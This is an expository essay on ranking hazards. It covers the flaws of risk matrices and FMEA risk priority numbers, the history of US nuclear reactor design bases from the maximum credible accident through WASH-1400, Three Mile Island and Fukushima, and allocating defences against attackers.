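Cox looked for colourings that would avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, sets out the three conditions a colouring must meet. First, every hazard in a red cell must have a larger risk than every hazard in a green one. Second, a small rise in frequency and severity must not move a hazard directly from green to red. Third, hazards of equal risk must have the same colour as far as the grid allows, at least at the two extremes. On a three-by-three grid with three colours,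 only one pattern meets all three conditions.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High frequency** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium frequency** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low frequency** | Green | Green | Green |

The bottom row, which holds the rarest hazards, is green all the way across, so these hazards get the lowest priority however severe they are. The row is green because its frequency class extends down to zero, so even the cell for the highest severity includes hazards with almost no expected loss. An organisation that wants rare disasters to stand out can colour that cell yellow or red, but the colours will then no longer follow frequency multiplied by severity, and the organisation should say that it has given severity extra weight.

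### Twelve blood-borne infections

Cox's inversion is a mathematical possibility, so Vatanpour and colleagues looked for it in real data. They chose infections that patients can catch from donated blood, because health authorities had estimated how common each one was. Their figures for 12 infections, mostly among blood donors, came from Canadian reports covering 1987 to 1996. They graded severity using criteria from Britain's National Health Service, and each grade corresponded to a number, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease.

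The more severe infections were indeed much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between severity and frequency (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite). The matrix still put the 12 infections in broadly the right order, although by Cox's argument it should have ranked them poorly. The Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, had a calculated risk of 90 and was rated medium, above everything in the low category.

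The matrix was much worse at distinguishing the low risks. They ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference, but all had the same colour. An official with money to tackle only one of these infections could not have used the matrix to choose which one.

The researchers had to generate data to find an actual inversion. None of the 12 infections lay in the middle of the frequency range, so they fitted a curve to the real figures and used it to create four imaginary infections in that gap. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, came out as medium. TT virus, a common and mild infection, came out as low, although the curve gave it a risk of 10. Its risk calculated directly from the data was 3, which is still six times the larger of those two risks.

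This is fairly weak evidence that matrices mislead people in practice, and also weak evidence that they are safe, because the real data had a gap where problems were most likely. The risk figures are rough too. HIV's calculated risk is 0.1 and Epstein-Barr's is 900 times as large, mainly because nine in ten donors carry Epstein-Barr. Presumably most patients carry it too, and receiving it again does them little harm. The calculation therefore probably uses the wrong frequency, and a health service that followed it mechanically would make a serious mistake.

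Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep the matrix, but only as one input to decisions. They recommended that analysts check whether more severe events are likely to be less frequent and, where data exist, compare the matrix's colours with a calculated risk.

### Defences and repairs

Practitioners often defend the matrix by arguing that the conversation around it is more useful than the colours. The risk consultant Julian Talbot takes this view in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017). He accepts Cox's criticisms but points out that other tools can also rank hazards wrongly, that good data are usually lacking, and that it seldom matters whether a risk is third or fourth on a list. He also notes that matrices don't assess timeframes, a limitation missing from Cox's list. The risk of an incident in the next two weeks may be very different from the risk over ten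 years. This limitation is serious for the archive because broken encryption belongs in the lowest frequency class for ten years and in a much higher one afterwards.

Krisper concludes the opposite and would abandon matrices. Analysts would instead estimate a plausible range for each quantity, use a computer to draw thousands of random combinations from those ranges, and plot the chance of losing more than any given amount. Talbot's objection about missing data doesn't rule this out, because anyone who can place a hazard in the class "once in ten to a hundred years" has already supplied a range. Recording that range as numbers keeps information that would be lost by recording only a colour. The main drawback is the time this takes, and for a workshop that has to get through 60 hazards in an afternoon, a matrix may be good enough to find the dozen that need numbers.

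Analysts can also easily make a matrix less dangerous by spacing both scales in tenfold steps and colouring the cells along diagonals. Moving up one class in frequency and down one in severity then leaves the priority unchanged. Each cell still covers a hundredfold range of risk, so two hazards on neighbouring diagonals can be ranked in the wrong order, but only if their risks differ by no more than a factor of ten. Hazards two or more diagonals apart are always in the right order. In the fuel-leak example, the analyst would need more classes at the top of the frequency scale, since five spills an hour is 840 times as frequent as one a week and the two should never have shared a class.

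*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), by two researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, starts from a fault in how some weather warning matrices define severity. If a service issues a warning when any class of rain has at least a 10% chance, a forecaster who sees a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain issues no warning. Another who sees an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse issues one. The first forecast is more alarming, with a 27% chance of at least moderate rain.

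Taggart and Wilke fix this by nesting the classes, so that "moderate" becomes "moderate or worse". Forecasters must give a probability for every class. Each probability leads to a warning level, and the highest level applies. They also devised a way to score the forecasts against what happened. In a simulation of a million days, a forecaster with good information who followed the rules scored better than forecasters who had less information or who shifted the thresholds to warn more or less often. This confirms that the scoring works as intended, but it doesn't show that the method makes the public safer.

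They also stopped treating the colours as probability multiplied by severity. Their matrix sets thresholds for action, which the service agrees in advance, and they noted that ranking by the product would be inconsistent with it. This answers Cox's criticism by changing what the matrix is for. A dike authority could sensibly use such a matrix to decide when to call out its crews. But the archive's designers must choose between threats, and the matrix would still leave two threats tied if both required action.

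*Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* (Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, 2025) tested another fix in a survey of healthcare professionals, who assessed the same scenarios on an ordinary risk matrix and on a chart where they could mark a range for both probability and damage. Their answers differed systematically between the two methods, particularly for probability. This suggests that the format affects people's estimates, but it doesn't show which estimates were more accurate.

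### Risk priority numbers

Manufacturers often rank failures with a third method, failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team goes through a product or a production process part by part and writes down how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the method dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

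An analysis can run to hundreds of lines, so the team needs an order in which to deal with them. Traditionally it gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10: severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$), which is how often the cause arises, and detection ($D$), which is higher when the failure is harder to catch in time. The product is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

It runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team starts with the highest.

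The scores are ranks, which put failures in order but don't measure how far apart they are. A failure with a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one with a severity of 4, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no definite meaning. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method seriously flawed for this reason, among others.

Multiplying scores can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even when every score is correct. In an invented example using only two of the three scores, failure X has a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 2, which gives 8. Failure Y scores 3 on both, which gives 9, so the team deals with Y first. Suppose a severity of 3 means a loss of $1,000 and a severity of 4 means $100,000, while an occurrence of 2 means once in 100 years and an occurrence of 3 means once in ten. The expected loss is then $1,000 a year from X but only $100 a year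 from Y.

*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes the uneven results of multiplying severity, occurrence and detection scores. Only 12% of the values between 1 and 1,000 can occur, and the highest value below 1,000 is 900. Some values, such as 60, 72 and 120, can each come from 24 different combinations of scores. A one-point disagreement about severity changes the product by 64 if occurrence and detection are both 8, but by only 1 if they are both 1.

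One remedy is to add the scores. If each extra point on any scale represents an increase by the same factor, such as ten, adding the points is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Car makers add digits in the same way to grade their electronics. The 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, includes this method. The sums cover every whole number from 3 to 30, although as many as 75 combinations of scores can share a total. Ciani and colleagues compared addition with several other formulas and found that none removed every defect without introducing another.

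The detection score causes a separate problem. Krisper asks whether a hazard is less severe because somebody can detect it. Detection doesn't change the severity, but it does make the harm less frequent, as when an inspector catches a cracked part before it leaves the factory. The detection score is therefore a second estimate of frequency, and a team can easily count the same inspection under both occurrence and detection.

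### Severity first: the car industry's action priority

The most serious practical objection to the risk priority number is that it gives severity, occurrence and detection equal weight. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, compares a failure scored 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one scored 3, 8 and 10. Both have a risk priority number of 240. Inspectors would catch most cases of the first failure, but the few they missed could kill a customer. Customers would often encounter the second failure, but it would only annoy them.

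In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. The change came in a joint handbook, announced in AIAG (2019), from the Automotive Industry Action Group and the German Association of the Automotive Industry. The two bodies had published separate FMEA manuals, so a supplier with customers in both countries might have to do the work twice. Teams still score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they look up the result in a table instead of multiplying the scores. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an American engineering standard for the same kind of analysis, also introduced the method.

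Barsalou gives three failures that all have a risk priority number of 100 but end up with different priorities:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |

For a high priority, the team must improve the product or process, or else write down a strong reason why the existing precautions are enough. For a medium priority, it should do one or the other. A low priority requires nothing, though the team may still act. The priority is a guide to what to do next, and the handbook doesn't present it as a measure of the size of the risk.

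Although this table puts severity first, a failure that could kill somebody still gets a low priority if its occurrence score is 1, however hard it is to detect. The older practice was stricter on this point. According to Quality Digest, any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention whatever its risk priority number. A team that relies on the new table alone therefore has to be very sure of its lowest occurrence scores. For software and other parts whose failure rates nobody can test, an occurrence score of 1 may be only a guess.

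To see how much work the change would save, Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of scores. Under the old method, which required action at a risk priority number of 100 or more, 5,141 of them needed an improvement. Only 3,199 had a high action priority, a reduction of 38%, but acting on the medium priorities as well would eliminate that reduction. Under the old threshold, 625 of the low-priority combinations would have required action, and 249 of the high-priority ones would not have. Real scores are not random, and Barsalou notes that a company whose products can do more serious harm would have more high priorities. The simulation also measures only the amount of work required, not whether the new table prevents more accidents.

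Risk priority numbers are still used elsewhere. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) used them to compare three ways of checking a patient's treatment. It is a white paper for the Particle Therapy Co-Operative Group, an international association for cancer treatment with proton and other particle beams. Experts scored 44 possible failures, first with no check and then with each check in place. Analysing the machine's log files reduced the total score by 40.3%, measuring the beam by 34.7%, and recalculating the dose independently by 8.5%.

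Emert and colleagues accept nearly all the standard criticisms, including a finding that experienced assessors' numbers can differ by a factor of ten. They defend a narrower use, in which assessors score one workflow by the same rules before and after a change, and readers look at broad patterns instead of single rankings or absolute levels. This is partly reasonable, because a common starting point removes some inconsistency between hospitals. But a percentage reduction still treats ranks as quantities, and different spacing between the ranks could change the order of two close results. The gap between 40.3% and 34.7% is too small to be strong evidence that one check is better. Emert and colleagues do not name a best check either, and recommend combining the checks because each catches failures the others miss.

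### The largest threat and the best purchase

How an organisation should spend its money depends on how much each measure would reduce the loss and what it would cost, and even a perfect ranking of threats would not show this. Cox, who attacks the matrix, and Talbot, who defends it, agree on this point. Cox argued that the categories in a matrix cannot support an effective allocation of resources, and Talbot regards choosing the remedies as a separate job for the risk manager. Talbot gives the example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen, where somebody might slip. The risk is low on any sensible scale, but the organisation should call a plumber because the repair would cost very little.

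Suppose the archive's designers can buy two measures for the first version's three years. One costs 10 and halves the number of break-ins. The other costs 2 and prevents three-quarters of operator errors.

| Measure | Expected loss over 3 years without it | Loss prevented | Cost | Loss prevented per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against break-ins | 60 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Against operator error | 12 | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |

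Break-ins are the larger threat, but the measure against operator error prevents more loss per unit spent. With a budget of 12, the designers should buy both, since each prevents more than it costs. With a budget of 5, they can afford only the measure against operator error.

A budget of 10 can't cover both measures. If the designers start with the one that prevents more loss per unit of cost, they spend 2, prevent a loss of 9, and can't afford the other with the remaining 8. If they spend all 10 on break-ins, they prevent a loss of 30. Ranking measures by loss prevented per unit of cost works well when there are many small ones, but when there are only a few large ones, designers should compare the combinations they can afford.

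The table also assumes that neither measure affects the other threat. That may be true of a checklist for operators or a better alarm, but the archive's main design choices reduce one threat while increasing the other. Suppose the measure against operator error consists of spare copies and extra people with access, and makes break-ins 15% more frequent. It then prevents a loss of 9 from operator error but adds a loss of 9 from break-ins, so the organisation spends 2 without reducing its total losses. Suppose the measure against break-ins removes copies and access, and makes operator errors 50% more frequent. It then prevents a loss of 30 and adds one of 6, which reduces total losses by 24 at a cost of 10.

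For choices like these, the designers should add up the expected loss from every threat under each complete design, and include the cost:

| Design | Operator error | Break-ins | Cost | Total over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 12 | 60 | 0 | 72 |
| Built around operator error | 3 | 69 | 2 | 74 |
| Built around break-ins | 18 | 30 | 10 | 58 |

On these figures, the first version should guard mainly against break-ins, and the measure that looked like better value would leave the organisation slightly worse off than doing nothing.

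## Nuclear reactors: built for the largest pipe break, endangered by small ones

The archive's designers could compare total losses because they had a frequency for every threat. The first designers of nuclear reactors had no such figures, so they designed plants to survive the worst accident they considered believable. American regulators relied on this approach for decades, and their experience is probably the best-documented test of choosing a main threat by severity.

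### Distance as the only safeguard

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, set up a committee of experts to review reactor safety. The physicist Edward Teller led it. Its members could imagine a disastrous release of radiation but could not estimate how likely one was, so they proposed keeping people out of reach. Bartel gives their rule for the radius of the empty zone around a reactor:

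$$\text{radius in miles} = 0.01 \times \sqrt{\text{power in kilowatts}}$$

The B reactor at Hanford ran at 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of that is 500, and a hundredth of 500 is 5, so the reactor needed a radius of 5 miles, or about 79 square miles of land. The area is proportional to the power, so a commercial reactor such as Surry 1 in Virginia, which produces 2,441,000 kilowatts of heat, would have needed a radius of 15.6 miles and about 770 square miles, more than the area of Greater London.

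The rule depended only on how much harm a reactor could do, so an owner could not get a smaller zone by adding equipment that made an accident less likely. It failed even at Hanford, a remote government reservation, where the zones around some reactors reached past the boundary. The government needed the plutonium and would not shut the reactors down. The committee then asked General Electric, which ran the site, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any.

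### The maximum credible accident

Power stations have to be fairly near their customers, so commercial reactors had to rely on engineering rather than distance to protect the public. The main barrier was the containment, a strong and nearly leaktight building around the reactor. In 1962 the AEC issued a regulation on where reactors could be built, which introduced the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that a site and its containment had to cope with. According to the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history of how American regulators have dealt with meltdowns, applicants had to assume that the core melted and instantly released all its noble gases, half its iodine and 1% of its other solids into the containment. They also assumed that the containment would hold.

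The AEC acknowledged when explaining the rule that worse accidents were conceivable, "although highly improbable" (quoted in NRC 1997).

The reference event for the cooling equipment was a sudden break in the largest pipe of the reactor's cooling system. Even after the chain reaction stops, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which melts at about 2,800°C. An emergency core cooling system therefore pumps in replacement water. A large break empties the system quickly and the pressure collapses, so the pumps meant for large breaks deliver a lot of water at low pressure. The AEC later wrote its emergency cooling criteria into a regulation, 10 CFR 50.46, with the large break as the ultimate test.

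Engineers expected a plant designed for the largest pipe break to handle smaller ones too. If the pumps could replace the water lost through the biggest pipe, they could presumably replace what leaked from a smaller one, and a building that withstood the steam from a large break would withstand less steam. They call an accident used this way a bounding case. It saves a great deal of analysis, and nobody has to estimate a frequency. The reasoning is valid only if the smaller accident is a weaker version of the larger one. In the encrypted archive, for example, encryption strong enough to resist every future attack would not stop an operator from deleting the wrong file.

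By the mid-1960s reactors had grown so much that the containment was no longer a separate line of defence. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how experts reviewing two large plants in 1966 realised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Some advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted stronger containments. General Electric preferred to make the emergency cooling so redundant that designers could count on it to prevent a meltdown. The company also argued, correctly as it turned out, that the AEC's list of design events overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident.

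The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange for better cooling, but it shifted its emphasis towards cooling. A 1965 draft of its design criteria required the containment to survive a complete failure of the emergency cooling, whereas the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". The AEC also redirected its research from molten cores to tests of the cooling system. The choice of reference event thus determined the equipment, the standards and the research programme.

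### Why regulators distrusted probabilities

The AEC did try to find out how likely a disaster was. The 1957 study WASH-740 estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The experts the AEC consulted thought the chance was around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but this was only their opinion. When a congressional committee asked for an update in 1964, the worst-case estimate rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had become larger.

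To put these figures in context, the AEC hired Planning Research Corporation to estimate the probability of a major accident. The company concluded from the short operating record that one would happen at most once in 500 reactor-years, which allowed for up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined failure data, system diagrams and judgement, put the probability of a catastrophe at between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year. The lowest figure implies that a single reactor would have a catastrophe once every $10^{16}$ years on average, or about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

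The two estimates did not strictly contradict each other, since the first was an upper limit that mainly reflected a lack of experience. But they differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC could not use either to reassure anyone, and it left the update unpublished.

According to Bartel, the AEC attributed much of the error to common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts at once. Multiplying the parts' separate failure rates then gives far too low a probability that they all fail together, as it does for aircraft computers that share a power supply.

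The same mistake affected estimates for the system that stops the chain reaction by pushing control rods into the core. General Electric put the chance of its failing when needed at about one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense", and the AEC's staff preferred one in 1,000. Actual failures supported the staff's view. Giachetti's 1989 study of such failures, *Contribution of Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) to Core Melt*, reports that a sticky coating had disabled shutdown relays at the Kahl reactor in Germany in 1963. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown at Salem 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, failed twice in four days, although the manufacturers had claimed less than one failure in a million demands. Both times the operators had to stop the reactor by hand.

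The regulators were right to reject these numbers, but without better ones they had no way to learn that a small accident might deserve more attention than a dramatic one.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. About 60 people worked on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, so the NRC published the report as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400. It covered two plants, Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania and Surry 1.

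The study combined two kinds of diagram, which *Sensitivity Analysis of the Reactor Safety Study* (Parkinson, Rasmussen and Hinkle, 1979) explains. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails. Every path through the tree ends with the core either safe or melted. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system, such as the emergency pumps, to the broken parts, maintenance work and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree, and the analyst multiplies them along each path. For the paths that end in a melted core, the analyst then estimates how the containment might fail, how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people live there.

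Experts had long supposed that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The August 1974 draft estimated the chance at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly 60 times as high. It also found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than earlier studies had predicted. According to Wellock, the largest contributors to the risk were apparently minor accidents such as small pipe breaks, along with human error and common-cause failures, rather than the accidents in the design basis.

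### What could melt the core at Surry

Giachetti recalculated the results for Surry from the study's tables. He removed a smoothing step that had inflated the totals and slightly raised the failure rate of the shutdown system. A "transient" is any disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down, such as a turbine trip. An "interfacing-system break" lets high-pressure water from the reactor burst into a connected low-pressure system. The third column is the rate of core melts divided by the frequency of the event.

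| Initiating event | Frequency per year | Chance that it melts the core | Core melts per million years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pipe break | 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 17.0 | 39% |
| Transient | 10 | About 1 in 760,000 | 13.1 | 30% |
| Medium pipe break | 3 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Interfacing-system break | 4 in 1 million | 100% | 4.0 | 9% |
| Large pipe break | 1 in 10,000 | 3.1% | 3.1 | 7% |
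| Rupture of the reactor vessel | 1 in 10 million | 100% | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Earthquake | 4.9 in 10,000 | About 1 in 4,900 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

A large break was nearly twice as likely as a small one to melt the core, but small breaks were ten times as common, so they contributed more than five times as much to the risk of a meltdown. A single transient was very unlikely to melt the core, but Surry had about ten a year, and together they contributed four times as much to the risk as large breaks did.

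Every accident in the table ends in a melted core. The AEC had thus ranked accidents by how violently they started instead of how much harm they caused. Some meltdowns are worse than others, because an interfacing-system break can let radioactive material bypass the containment, and a failed shutdown can put the containment building under high pressure. But the size of the broken pipe is a poor predictor of either outcome.

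Small breaks would have been the greater threat at Surry even if designers had not worked so hard on large ones, so that work doesn't justify the old method there. With no emergency cooling at all, almost any pipe break would eventually melt the core, and small breaks would still cause ten times as many meltdowns as large ones. In general, though, ranking threats in a finished design can mislead, because a threat that the design handles well will always look small.

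The ranking of accident causes also varied between plants. Transients in which the reactor failed to shut down accounted for less than 10% of the meltdown risk at Surry but 40% at Peach Bottom. A single reference event for every reactor was therefore bound to suit some plants badly.

Even at one plant, no single failure accounted for most of the danger. Parkinson and colleagues varied the study's figures and found that making any one system or type of component a hundred times more reliable would reduce the risk to the public by less than half. Their results suggested that reducing human error might help. They published this in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

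### The Lewis review

By then the study had been discredited, largely because of its summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with everyday dangers. It put an American's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident. Unlike the car figure, which came from counting deaths, the reactor figure came from multiplying many uncertain estimates.

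After a congressman complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review it. Their September 1978 review praised its method and found that the study had made reactor safety more rational, worked out the structure of many accident sequences, and shown how to calculate risk where data existed. They also drew attention to its findings on transients, small breaks and human error, which the regulations had not dealt with adequately.

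They criticized the study for greatly understating its uncertainty, relying on optimistic assumptions about evacuation and a doubtful weather model, and handling earthquakes, fires and human error badly. It also considered only reactors running at full power. They thought the summary went far beyond what the analysis could support. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against uncritical use of the absolute figures.

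That warning was sensible, but errors that make a total badly wrong can leave a ranking unchanged. If every frequency in the Surry table were ten times too low, small breaks would still rank first. Robert Bernero, a senior NRC official, thought regulators had paid too little attention to this use of the study. In 1983 he said that the nuclear community had been preoccupied with safety goals and had neglected applications that "had anticipated a TMI-type event", as quoted in *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000), a critique of reactor risk studies for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

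### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps failed in the secondary cooling system of the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This system carries heat away from the water that cools the core. The reactor shut down and backup pumps started, but a maintenance error kept them from delivering water. Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling system until a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed.

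The plant now had a small coolant leak that its operators did not know about. They misjudged the water level and turned off pumps that the core needed. The remaining water boiled, and about half the fuel melted before they regained control. The molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and people living nearby received no significant dose of radiation.

Designing for a large break did not cover this accident, contrary to the bounding argument, because a small break poses different problems. The pressure in the reactor stays high, so the big low-pressure pumps are of little use and the plant depends on smaller pumps that can push water in against the pressure. The accident also develops slowly. After a large break, automatic systems have to act at once and leave the operators little to do, whereas a small break gives operators time to intervene, which can help or make things worse.

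WASH-1400 identified small breaks as a route to a melted core and correctly predicted that the damage would mostly stay contained. It did not include this particular accident, because its model of Surry, which had a different manufacturer, contained no path in which operators switched off the pumps after misreading a meter. A better ranking would have led engineers and trainers to focus on small breaks, but they would still have had to work out the details.

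The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 that the "stylized design basis accident review approach" was no longer sufficient. Designers did not have to consider some important accidents, and reviewers paid far too little attention to how operators would behave. The NRC then required 132 types of action across the industry, of which only 39 involved new or modified equipment. Another 31 were changes to procedures, and the rest were analyses and reports.

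### The case for the old method

The containment at Three Mile Island worked in an accident its designers had not analysed. Beckner, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Containment Performance Improvement Program* that engineers design these buildings for the pressure, heat and radiation of design basis accidents, with some safety margin. The building resists pressure from any source, so strength provided for a large break also helps in other accidents. Emergency pumps are more specialised, because each works only over a certain range of pressure. Designing for the most severe event therefore worked much better for the containment, the final barrier, than for the equipment meant to keep the core from melting.

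The NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) relied partly on this margin in concluding that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public and needed no new general rule for severe accidents. Containments had not been designed for every kind of meltdown, but they could hold much of the radioactive material in some, and the large containments used at many pressurised-water reactors might cope with a wide range. But the same document calls accidents beyond the design basis the major risk to the public from reactor accidents.

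One commissioner, James Asselstine, dissented. He objected that nobody had tested a containment in a large meltdown, and that the majority had used a middle estimate of meltdown frequency and ignored the range around it. He estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at an American reactor before 2000 at between 0.1% and 20%. No such accident occurred, but that is only slight evidence for the majority's view, because even at 20% the accident would probably not have happened.

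Asselstine's argument about the meltdown estimates themselves was stronger. By then, American power reactors had run for a little over 800 reactor-years. At the draft study's rate of one meltdown in 17,000 reactor-years, the expected number of meltdowns over that time was about 0.05, yet one core had already partly melted. A single accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the estimate that had shocked the industry was, if anything, too low.

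### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Operators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant followed their emergency procedures and had emergency power to cool the reactors. Then a tsunami larger than the plant could withstand arrived. The emergency power failed, then other vital systems failed, and three reactor cores melted.

The failure at Fukushima was the opposite of the one at Three Mile Island, where designers had concentrated on an extreme event and overlooked a modest one. The tsunami at Fukushima was more extreme than the plant's designers had assumed. Designing for the most severe case works well for floods, because a wall that keeps out a 15-metre wave also keeps out a 5-metre one. A design based on a more severe tsunami would therefore have protected the plant better without neglecting smaller waves.

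Ranking by frequency would not necessarily have caught the problem. WASH-1400 considered only four kinds of external event: earthquakes, tornadoes, aircraft crashes and fragments from broken turbines. Its table for Surry therefore had no row for a flood from outside, which had the same effect on the total as giving such a flood a probability of zero. The earthquake estimate was also weak, because the analysts had not used event trees or fault trees for external hazards as they had for broken pipes.

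The study had nevertheless identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger. A wave, a storm or a fire can cause it. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, and operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely. Designers don't need a complete list of causes if they prepare for the loss of power itself and store the equipment for it where the event that cuts the power cannot reach it.

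After Fukushima, the NRC took a step in this direction by ordering American plants to add equipment and strategies for accidents beyond their design basis, and to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards. In *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, Nourbakhsh proposes going further, with an "extended" design basis that would limit the radiation released in the more frequent of these accidents.

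### Choosing events by frequency and consequence

The idea of considering an accident's frequency and severity together is older than WASH-1400. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a curve that gave the highest acceptable frequency for each size of radioactive release. He believed that the public feared one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve to lower the limit for large releases further. Anyone reading the curve could see how much extra weight he had given to severity.

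A current method for new types of reactor works in a similar way. Southern Company's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (2019), the result of a project that the US Department of Energy helped to fund, sorts whole sequences of events by their average frequency:

| Class | Frequency per plant-year |
|---|---|
| Anticipated occurrence | 1 in 100 or more |
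| Design basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Beyond design basis event | 1 in 2 million to 1 in 10,000 |

Designers compare the frequency and radiation dose of each sequence with a target. They also turn the design basis events into a stricter set of design basis accidents. For these accidents, they assume that only equipment classed as safety-related works, and they must show that the dose stays within the legal limit. The method still has reference accidents, but designers derive them from an analysis of the particular plant instead of starting from a break in the largest pipe.

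For example, a small break leading to a melted core at Surry had a frequency of about 1 in 59,000 a year. Under this scheme, it would be a beyond design basis event, and the designers would have to evaluate it. A large break leading to a meltdown, at about 1 in 320,000 a year, would be in the same class, and the size of the pipe would give it no special status.

American reactors can now be licensed under a rule designed for this sort of risk analysis. The rule, 10 CFR Part 53, has been in force since 29 April 2026. It applies to any type of reactor and allows more flexibility in design and operation based on risk analyses. The NRC (2026) described it as the first new framework for licensing reactors in decades. It is an additional option and did not itself repeal the older regulations, including the large-break rule, which the AEC and NRC had written for water-cooled reactors. The NRC also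 announced that further rules would follow within months.

The new approach depends much more heavily on the estimates than the old one did. Lochbaum compared two plants built to the same standard design, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri, and found that their owners' figures for some events differed by a factor of 10 to 20. Watts Bar in Tennessee at first appeared 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant Sequoyah, but a recalculation reduced that to twice as likely. These examples are from the 1990s, and methods have improved since. But a tenfold error is enough to move an event from one class to the next, which changes the protection that designers have to provide.

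## When the threat is an attacker who can choose a target

Attackers can look at the defences before choosing what to attack, whereas a reactor's pipes do not respond to engineers' work on its pumps. A record of past attacks shows what attackers did against the old defences, so it may no longer predict what they will do once a defender acts on it.

The encrypted archive's figures have this weakness. They favoured a first version built around break-ins, because a measure costing 10 halves break-ins and so prevents a loss of 30 over three years. But the intruders it stops may look for another way in, such as a stolen staff password. If half of them succeed, the measure prevents a loss of only 15. The total for that design then rises from 58 to 73, slightly worse than the 72 for doing nothing.

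### A game with two targets

Suppose a defender has two buildings. A successful attack would do 100 units of damage at the larger and 60 at the smaller. The defender has a total protection of 0.8 to divide between them, and protection of 0.3 on a building means that 30% of attacks on it fail. One attacker can see this division and will attack the building where the expected damage is greater.

| Protection on larger | Protection on smaller | Expected loss if the larger is attacked | Expected loss if the smaller is attacked | Loss the attacker can cause |
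|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Putting everything on the larger building sends the attacker to the smaller one. To find the best division, let $x$ be the protection on the larger building and make the two expected losses equal:

$$100(1 - x) = 60\,(1 - (0.8 - x))$$

This gives $x = 0.55$ and a loss of 45 at either building. Moving any protection from one building to the other would raise the loss at the building it came from, and the attacker would target that building.

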